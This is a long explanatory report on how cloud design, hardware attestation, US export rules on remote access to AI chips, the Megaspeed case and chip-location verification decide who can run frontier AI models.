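# Controlling who can run frontier AI models: cloud access, hardware trust and datacenter security

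## What running a frontier model in a cloud requires, and who holds each part

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Access control is the mix of technical checks, contracts and laws that companies and governments use to decide who can run one, on whose machines and for what purpose. Developers and governments want to restrict the strongest models to approved users, because a model that helps a hospital find security flaws in its software can help an intruder find them too. This conflicts with customers' desire for quick answers, private data and control of their own machines.

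It is feasible to control who can run frontier models because they run on scarce, expensive chips, most of which are in large datacenters. Whoever controls the chips, the accounts used to access them and the encryption keys has considerable influence over who can use a model.

### Weights, accelerators and inference

A model's weights are its learned numbers, stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the developer. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Training is the earlier and far larger computation that sets the weights. Both happen on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

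Open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download, are the clearest public evidence of the hardware a frontier model needs. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. AMD (2026) measured the weights file at about 1.56 terabytes and split it over eight of its MI355X accelerator chips. Each chip holds 191 GiB of weights in its 288 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and a conversation of a million tokens takes another 14 GiB per chip.

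All of Kimi K3's weights have to stay in the chips' memory, even though each token uses only a small fraction of them. Nearly every layer of Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, contains 896 blocks of weights called "experts", and each token passes through 16 of them. The next token may need a different 16, and fetching them from a disk would take too long.

The number of chips needed to run a frontier model depends on their generation. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300s and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, ran it on 32 H100s, which are older still.

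That is the minimum, and in *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked accelerators. When the model's experts are spread over many chips, the chips exchange data at every layer, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack addresses this by joining 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one. Nvidia says the link carries 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, 14 times the speed of PCIe Gen5, a standard connection inside servers.

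The gain from spreading experts over more GPUs depends on the load. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 64 GPUs instead of eight, so that each GPU held six experts per layer instead of 48. At a moderate load, the time for one expert layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. The wider spread did not reduce the work with a single token per GPU or with very large batches.

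A rack like this needs a datacenter. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that the newer GB300 version uses 2.12 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, or roughly 150 kilowatts for 72 chips. Serving a very large model to thousands of people takes racks of chips, but running it at all takes far fewer, somewhere between eight and a few dozen.

### The layers of a cloud

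Most companies rent such machines in another company's datacenters, an arrangement called the cloud. Different people can see and change different things at each layer of the cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a convenient example because it has published the design of its servers, the Nitro System. The description of Nitro below relies on Amazon's own account, and other clouds differ.

The lowest layer is the building. A guard or repair technician with access to the machines can unplug them, carry off a disk or, with skill and equipment, tap the connection between processor and memory. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict checks at the perimeter and at the door. AWS also encrypts the memory of various types of server to defend against tampering at the memory connection.

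The next part is the hardware and its firmware, the low-level software inside chips and circuit boards. Someone who can alter firmware can undermine everything that runs above it, and the victim may never notice. Protection starts from a root of trust, a component that all later checks of the machine rely on. It usually has a secret key fixed at manufacture. The checks use measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (a kind of fingerprint) of the firmware or software loaded on the machine. AWS uses a dedicated security chip to start each server securely and to guard its firmware against unauthorised changes.

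Cloud operators use software called a hypervisor to split one physical machine among customers. The hypervisor allocates memory, so an administrator with full control of the hypervisor can read whatever a customer's program keeps in memory, including prompts and decrypted weights. AWS writes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators this access, whereas its own Nitro system gives operators only a restricted interface with no all-powerful "root" user.

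The control software sits above the hypervisor, and staff and customers use it to create machines, attach disks and shut things down. AWS says that even its most privileged operators work through audited interfaces that cannot reach customers' workloads, and that outside reviewers such as the security firm NCC Group have validated this approach. That assurance covers reading customers' workloads, but a cloud operator can still switch off a machine it owns.

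The top layer is the customer's own account, which is often the least secure. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* rules out access by any AWS employee, and advises customers with very sensitive data to consider shutting out their own administrators too, who can otherwise get in. A thief with a stolen login to this account may be able to copy the weights even if the layers below are secure. The copying would at least cause a lot of egress, meaning data leaving a protected network, because the weights are 1.56 terabytes.

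### Five parties and what they fear

Five parties have a stake in running a frontier model in a cloud: the model developer, the cloud operator, the chipmaker, the customer and the government. These are roles, and one company can fill several. For example, Moonshot AI develops Kimi K3 and sells access to it from its own servers, and AWS operates a cloud and designs some of its hardware.

Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the distrust among the developer, the customer and whoever runs the machines. The developer fears that an administrator will copy the weights. The customer fears that the operator will read its data during processing, and that the developer will misuse or leak it. The operator fears that malicious code in a customer's workload will break out and take over the cluster. Nvidia sells the remedy, but these fears are real. The paper leaves out developers' fear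 of distillation, in which a customer trains a rival model on the answers it gets, and customers' fear of losing a service they have built their business on.

The chipmaker is less directly involved, but everyone else has to trust it, because any check that relies on a secret key inside a chip is only as reliable as the chipmaker's protection of that key. The chipmaker has to worry about buyers who pass chips on to places where they are not supposed to go, and about a government that responds with tighter rules. Something like this happened in 2026, when the US Department of Commerce restricted how datacenters in Asia rent capacity to Chinese firms after a scandal involving Nvidia and a company named Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

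Governments fear that a rival state will steal the weights or use rented chips to build its own models, and they depend on private companies to notice. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. It ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance, and confidential computing, which protects data and weights while they are in use, fourth. The reasoning is that a handful of private labs face state-backed attackers that no company can hold off alone. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to those labs, though neither item is among the recommendations they disclose as good for the firm's business.

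### Three ways to run a model

A customer who already holds a model's weights, whether open ones or its own, can rent accelerators and run the model on them. Frontier developers do this when they run their closed models in another company's datacenter. The operator's best chance to refuse a customer comes before it hands over the machines, through a know-your-customer (KYC) check that verifies who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. If the model is open-weight, its developer plays no part and may never learn that the customer is running it.

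Far more often, the customer calls a hosted model, sending prompts and receiving answers over a network without receiving the weights. The host may be the developer or a cloud operator. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS, rather than the developer, then holds the customer's data. Some customers ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. Because every request passes through the host, the host can refuse some requests or close the account. It can also run a trusted access program, which gives verified users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets.

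The remaining option is for the developer to send encrypted weights to machines the customer owns. The weights and prompts must be decrypted while the chips work on them, and an administrator could then copy them out of memory. Confidential computing addresses this by doing the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. As NVIDIA describes it, the customer's machine first produces an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of what it is and what it has loaded. A remote service checks the attestation against the measurements of approved software. If it passes, a key broker, the service that guards the decryption key, releases the key straight into the protected memory.

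| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent accelerators, load your own copy | The customer, on the operator's machines | The customer, and the operator unless its design shuts staff out | The cloud operator |
| Call a hosted model | The developer, or a cloud operator with a copy | Whoever hosts the model | The host |
| Receive encrypted weights on your own machines | The customer has the file, the developer controls the key | The customer | The developer, by withholding the key; the customer |

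Some entries in the table need qualification. A machine that has already received the key can keep running until something forces it to request the key again, so there may be a delay before the developer can stop the service on the customer's own hardware. The developer also supplies the software that handles prompts inside the TEE, and a cautious customer will block that software's outbound traffic. For every row, the government can order a company within its jurisdiction to stop.

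### One company on all three routes

Suppose an insurer wants a model to read about 200 million tokens of medical claims a month and write 20 million tokens of summaries.

The insurer could download Kimi K3 and rent the chips to run it. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of its own H100s, which it priced at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month if run day and night. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. The claims stay in the insurer's own cloud account. Moonshot AI, which developed the model, cannot see them or switch anything off, but the cloud operator can shut everything down.

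Calling the same model from Moonshot AI's servers costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written at the July list price, or about $900 a month. Traffic would have to grow about fiftyfold before renting the 32 chips became cheaper, and the chips might not keep up. But calling Moonshot's servers sends patients' records to a company in Beijing, which the insurer's lawyers will not like. A closed model on Bedrock would keep the records with AWS, but the insurer would have to follow the host's rules and deal with the consequences when the host retires the model.

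If the insurer wants a closed model but its lawyers insist that nothing leave the premises, it has to buy servers with the right security features and find a developer willing to ship its weights. The insurer's administrators then store the weights but can't read them. If one of them installs unapproved firmware, the measurements will no longer match the expected values, and the server won't receive the key to decrypt the weights.

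### What open weights put out of reach

Most of the controls in this field act on an account, a key or a request passing through someone's server. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no account to close or key to withhold, and nobody can recall the weights.

The developer keeps some influence through the licence and the training data. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes the licence for Kimi K3's successor, whose weights came out in November 2026. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and the largest products must display the model's name. A criminal would ignore these commercial terms. Moonshot AI also removed cybersecurity data from the training, and the released model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for the unrestricted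 version. The handicap is modest, and since the licence lets users train the model further, a determined user could try to undo it.

The value of keeping a closed model in approved hands depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true lag could be longer, because labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to stretch to as much as nine months if closed developers get better at preventing distillation. On any of these figures, a model about as good on general tests is free to download within months, though a particular dangerous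 skill may take longer to follow.

The last requirement is chips, which US export rules classify by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The rules limit where the strongest chips may go, and newer restrictions also cover rentals. They appear to be slowing some Chinese model development. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has delayed releases because it lacks advanced accelerators. But running a model that is already public takes far less computing power than building a new one, and Chinese hardware may be enough. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has a small fraction of the computing power of Nvidia's newest chip, but it has 144 gigabytes of memory, so eleven of them would be enough to hold Kimi K3.

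## Deciding who may rent accelerators

Most people who need dozens of chips to run an open-weight model rent them, so the rental company is often the last one able to refuse. Until recently, its decision depended mostly on whether the customer could pay and whether chips were available. Since November 19, 2026, US export rules have also made datacenter operators worldwide accountable for who owns their customers and how much computing power those customers get.

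### From a new account to a reserved cluster

Opening an account with a large cloud takes minutes. The operator collects an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and checks the customer's name against official lists of sanctioned people and companies. For chips, the most important US list is the Entity List. Nobody may ship US-controlled goods to a company on it without a licence from the Commerce Department, which usually refuses.

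A new cloud account can rent few accelerators or none, because providers set quotas on how many chips of each kind it may run at once. The quota for the strongest chips often starts at zero. To raise it, the customer submits a request explaining what the chips are for and waits for a decision. Quotas exist mainly to ration scarce chips and to limit the damage from stolen payment cards, which thieves often use to mine cryptocurrency. They also give staff a reason to look at the customer before the chips start running.

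Customers usually rent large clusters by contract. A company that wants 500 chips for a year negotiates reserved capacity with a sales team, pays part of the price in advance and signs terms. The operator has the most leverage at this point. It can demand company registration records and the names of owners, forbid resale, require the customer to report a change of ownership and reserve the right to end the customer's access.

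Checking ownership means tracing it to the ultimate parent, the company at the top, because that is the owner that matters for US export purposes. Suppose the customer is a Singapore company. The Singapore register shows that a Hong Kong holding company owns 80% of it, and the Hong Kong register shows that a Shenzhen company owns the holding company. For US export purposes, the operator has a Chinese customer. Tracing ownership is harder when an owner is in a country with a closed register, or when a person holds the shares on someone else's behalf.

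Checking end use (what the customer will do with the chips) is harder still. A customer may say it is training a translation model. The operator can see how many chips are busy and how much data moves between them, but often not what they are computing, so it mostly has to judge whether the stated purpose fits the customer's size and business. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, whether an intermediary stands between the operator and a restricted company, and whether a use that was acceptable at installation has since changed.

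These checks take days of staff time, and a researcher who wants eight chips for an afternoon won't wait that long. It makes sense for operators to check small customers lightly and large ones closely, provided they can tell when several small customers are really one large one.

### How renting stayed outside the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

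That mattered little until the United States began restricting sales of powerful AI chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips could apparently still rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of the most advanced US chips, as companies built datacenters there to sell computing power into China.

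The Commerce Department tried other approaches first. In January 2024 it proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the exceptions: eighteen allies could receive chips freely, many other countries had national caps, and any buyer could receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 of total processing performance (TPP) a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, without a licence.

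The Diffusion Rule also introduced the first control on model weights. The control covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and developers would have needed permission to send those models' weights to datacenters in many countries.

The Trump administration never enforced any of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS dropped it in May 2025, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists the reasons BIS gave: needless burdens on industry, friction with countries placed in the "second tier", and harm to American innovation. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, which also ended the control on model weights. Other export and sanctions rules can still apply to a particular shipment of weights, but BIS no longer has a dedicated licence requirement for them.

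In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences, case by case, for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to approved buyers in China. One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that the buyer run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud provider that buys H200s must therefore screen its own customers to comply with US licence conditions.

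### What the November 2026 rule counts

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027. The rule also tightens controls on factories that make chips for Chinese designers, but its most novel part is section 744.24 of the export regulations, which covers datacenters.

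Under that section, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips or servers if it knows that they are going to a datacenter abroad that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The seller also counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

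A chip's TPP, based on its specification, is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. The factor of two is there because each step counts as two operations. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips.

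Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 400 H100s at a datacenter in Malaysia. That is 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold, so section 744.24 does not apply. The company then rents 400 more from the same operator at a site in Thailand. If the two sites are "linked datacenters", networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, their combined total is 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the threshold. The next seller that knowingly ships chips to support this arrangement needs a licence.

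| Hardware | TPP per unit | At one site | With as many again at a linked site | Most units under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 400 chips: 6,332,800 | 800 chips: 12,665,600 | 757 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 120 chips: 6,480,000 | 240 chips: 12,960,000 | 222 chips |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 2 racks: 7,776,000 | 4 racks: 15,552,000 | 3 racks |

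With the newer B300, 240 chips are enough to cross the threshold, which is just over three of Nvidia's large racks. Because the threshold is fixed, it will take fewer machines to reach it as chips improve. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year.

The threshold applies to the total across customers as well as sites. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive, so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would also put a datacenter over the threshold. An operator with many small Chinese customers therefore needs to keep a running total and know who owns even the customers it would otherwise accept without checking.

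### What fits under the threshold

A threshold of 12 million TPP allows a lot of compute for running a model but little for training one. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so the 757 H100s that fit under the threshold could run 23 copies. The B300s that fit under it could run 27 copies, at one eight-chip server per copy.

Training a model with 10^26 operations, the point at which the Diffusion Rule began to control weights, would by contrast take 757 H100s over ten years. Running day and night at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible figure for a training run, they would do about 9 × 10^24 operations a year. This fits BIS's stated aim in the rule, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, of hindering companies from countries of concern in training advanced models.

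The rule is therefore poorly suited to stopping someone from using a dangerous open model or training it further, since a few hundred chips are plenty for either. It mainly hinders companies that build frontier models or serve them to very large numbers of people.

Smaller datacenters can fall under an older control. A 2023 rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets that phrase to include cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a datacenter's computing power. If a Chinese firm rents 200 of a small datacenter's 300 H100s, its share is only about 3.2 million TPP, but that is two thirds of the total, so the chips needed a licence under BIS's interpretation.

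### Whose name is on the contract, and who benefits

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that a company with a Chinese ultimate parent has counted as Chinese since November 2023, wherever it operates. The new rule goes further for datacenters' customers, because the checks must cover control as well as ownership, whether direct or indirect. BIS says this is meant to keep companies from escaping the requirements through restructurings and spinoffs.

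The rules also cover intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as explaining that a licence may be necessary when the datacenter's customer is not from a listed country but trains models for, or provides models to, a company that is. One example would be a Japanese firm that rents 800 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing. Taken literally, the wording about providing models could also cover companies that sell access to hosted models, which have their own reasons to check who owns their users.

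It is hard for a chip seller to know any of this, so BIS now puts the burden of missing information on the seller. The seller must obtain enough information about the foreign datacenter's KYC checks to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. If the datacenter can't or won't answer, BIS treats that as a red flag and presumes that the seller knew. The seller must resolve the red flag before shipping anything. Sellers used to have some reason to avoid awkward questions, but now it is safer to ask them. The rule does less to catch false answers, because the seller sees the datacenter's paperwork, and it can be very difficult to tell a real customer list from a doctored one.

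### After delivery

Most export controls apply when goods cross a border, but this one also covers later changes in how the chips are used. Suppose a datacenter in Brazil bought 1,000 H100s for a local bank and two years later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. BIS regards that change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence even though no chip has moved. Whoever has the hardware is responsible, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and WilmerHale notes that datacenters run by US companies get no exemption. Sellers must warn buyers of these rules when they ship without a licence.

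Datacenters that were already over the threshold when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can stop an operator from getting the next generation of chips, but it can't switch off a machine in Johor. Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to a business whose chips become outdated so quickly, but a much weaker one to an operator that plans to close in two years anyway.

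Exports of any advanced AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, whatever the chip's use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports naming the parties, their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. US cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the licences their Malaysian competitors need. BIS has lacked a regularly updated record of how much computing power US companies have in those five countries, and the reports should provide one.

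The other provision is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which products or videos to show a user. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps need to run a lot of this software close to their foreign users. They may rent chips beyond the threshold if they use them exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or code doesn't qualify, even if it also makes recommendations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

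This exception is the hardest part of the rule to check. Customers can use the same accelerators to rank videos or to train a language model, and an operator that respects their privacy will see little difference. The operator could look for signs of a long training run, in which all the chips stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange data, but this would prove little because recommender systems need training too.

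### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed bought large numbers of Nvidia chips while US officials were investigating it. No court has found that it broke the law, so claims about it should be kept separate from official decisions.

The claims come largely from the press. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a 2025 New York Times investigation. By that account, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and allegedly either let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Johnson mentions later reports of $12 billion in deals. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls.

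Officials have established less. The US government opened an investigation in 2024. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, an official judgement that they might divert chips to unauthorised users, which requires far less proof than a conviction.

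Although much remains unsettled, the case exposes weaknesses in the checks. A lookup on the Entity List would have cleared Megaspeed at any time from the start of the investigation in 2024 until November 22, 2026. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and Senator Pete Ricketts demanded to know why this listing took so long. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list about 17 months earlier, but that list bound only Nvidia.

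If the reports about 7Road are right, Megaspeed was Chinese under the ultimate-parent test for as long as 7Road owned it, and selling it controlled chips after November 2023 required a licence. A check of only its Singapore registration would have missed this. Once a parent sells or spins off such a subsidiary, even tracing its ownership through every register finds no Chinese ultimate parent, which is why BIS now asks about control as well as ownership.

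One buyer can also hide behind several companies. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the affiliates on the list, including Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Commerce Department says that all six had some link to Megaspeed, which doesn't establish that Megaspeed split its orders among them. But a seller that checked only its customer's name would have had little reason to connect Apex Enterprise Solutions with the rest. As a remedy, BIS had issued a rule in September 2025 that automatically extends the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that rule on hold two months later.

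The best warning sign was probably the size of the order. Shilov describes Megaspeed's chief as little known in the AI and hardware industries. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2 billion buys about 67,000 accelerators, nearly ninety times the new rule's threshold if they were all H100s. Somebody had to be paying for and using that many chips, so it's fair to ask any new company placing such an order who its customers are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client and whether it had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee its export compliance.

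If the new rule had been in force in 2024, Nvidia would have had to obtain Megaspeed's checks on its own customers before shipping, and a refusal would have stopped the sale. That would have helped, but a company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also be willing to lie about its customers. A questionnaire also can't show whether the chips are still in the building. Inspections and location checks of the kind the Chip Security Act concerns are better suited to finding that out.

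### Objections from industry, and some replies

The most serious objection concerns BIS's legal authority. BIS told the cloud industry for more than fifteen years that selling computing capacity is not an export, and WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. BIS replies that the rule is a logical extension of its controls on chips. This is fairly convincing for new sales, because BIS is still licensing a shipment of hardware and has long refused shipments because of what the buyer would do with them. It is much weaker for chips already abroad, where BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer" of a machine that doesn't move. WilmerHale also finds that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

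Companies also object to how BIS treats past deployments. BIS maintains that its 2023 control always covered datacenters whose main user is a Chinese company, and it advises anyone who broke the control to come forward. National Law Review mocks this as a claim that the ban was there all along and nobody saw it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. The 2023 wording can support BIS's reading, but it is hard to blame companies for believing the older opinions, which BIS had not clearly withdrawn. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials paid that much in February 2026 over a different export violation, while Bosch, which reported itself, paid half the value of its shipments in June.

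Another complaint is that the checks are expensive and intrusive. A chip seller now has to collect information about its customer's customers and be able to hand it to the US government. A European drug company that rents chips in Singapore may not want its ownership details passed through its cloud provider to Nvidia and then to Washington. The ownership test does leave prompts, data and weights where they are, and these are much more sensitive than ownership details. But the recommender exception and the ban on training for a Chinese client depend on what the customer does with the chips, so the more seriously operators enforce those rules, the more closely they will have to examine their customers' activity.

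Critics have also long argued that restrictions drive customers to Chinese suppliers and cost American companies a market. That argument has some force over the long run, but Zhipu AI's reported shortage of accelerators suggests that Chinese chips don't yet fill the gap. The government will consider H200 sales to China while restricting the rental of the same chips in Malaysia. These policies are less contradictory than they look, because both the sales and the rentals require a licence and BIS reviews both case by case. Still, the administration was evidently divided. BIS's announcement, in its *News and Updates* (2026), unusually describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

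### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS had wanted the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of these controls, to let the Commerce Department restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology, including AI chips in a cloud. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the new rule in mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

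It would mainly settle the dispute over authority. BIS could require a licence for the remote access itself, without tying it to a shipment or a "transfer". A court challenge to the rule for existing datacenters would then be much weaker.

It could also close a gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers only foreign datacenters, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing power rented from a US facility. A Chinese-owned company that needs a licensed datacenter to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia could therefore rent them in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. US authorities can at least inspect a datacenter in Virginia and order its operator to stop, which is harder to do in Malaysia. But they would first have to learn about the customer, and the November rule does not include the 2024 proposal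 to make US clouds verify their foreign customers.

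## Checking where accelerators are

Export rules for chips depend on the chips staying where the seller delivered them. Smugglers have moved enough of them that Congress, Nvidia and outside researchers are working on ways to check where chips are. An inspector can visit the site, software on the server can report to the chipmaker, or a trusted computer can time how quickly the chip responds to a message.

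### How chips go missing

Most smuggled chips start with a legal sale. A shell company or distributor imports them into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, according to Erich Grunewald of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

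Nobody has a good total for smuggled chips. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and could trace only $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips along regional routes, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. That figure is best read as a minimum, since smugglers try not to leave traceable transactions.

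Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On December 1, 2026, he conceded under oath that some chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The company had called the diverted amount "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. The proportion may be small, but $1 billion buys roughly 33,000 chips.

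### Inspections and serial numbers

Inspectors need a list of the chips that should be in the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a visit in which the datacenter would send its inventory, serial numbers and a map of its racks in advance. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, read the serial numbers off the devices and compare them with what the company reported to BIS. BIS's own records are a poor starting point because they show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, and most buyers don't have to keep inventory logs.

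Sampling reduces the number of chips an inspector has to check. If 50 of a site's 1,000 chips are missing, an inspector who tries to locate 60 chosen at random from the 1,000 has a better than 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

That calculation fails if the datacenter has put something else in the rack. According to a 2026 indictment, apparently in the March case, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged an inspection with non-working replica servers that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present, look for tampering with the stickers and confirm that the equipment works.

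Visits are also expensive for an agency as small as BIS. Video tours, ideally with the auditor directing the camera, cost less, but a dishonest company could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Auditors could instead pick a few chips at random and ask the owner to send them back at short notice. An owner whose chips are in Shenzhen will struggle to produce the right ones in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, although nobody yet uses it for export controls, and honest customers would lose the use of those chips while they were in the post.

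### Software that reports to the maker

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program that the customer installs on each server. The program collects data on temperature, faults, software versions and inventory and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. NVIDIA (2026) has published the program's code so that customers can see what it does. Tom's Hardware reports that the tool estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. The software can't switch off a GPU or change how it behaves, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

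Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a voluntary maintenance tool, so a smuggler could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States will have to use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits, and that it will check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

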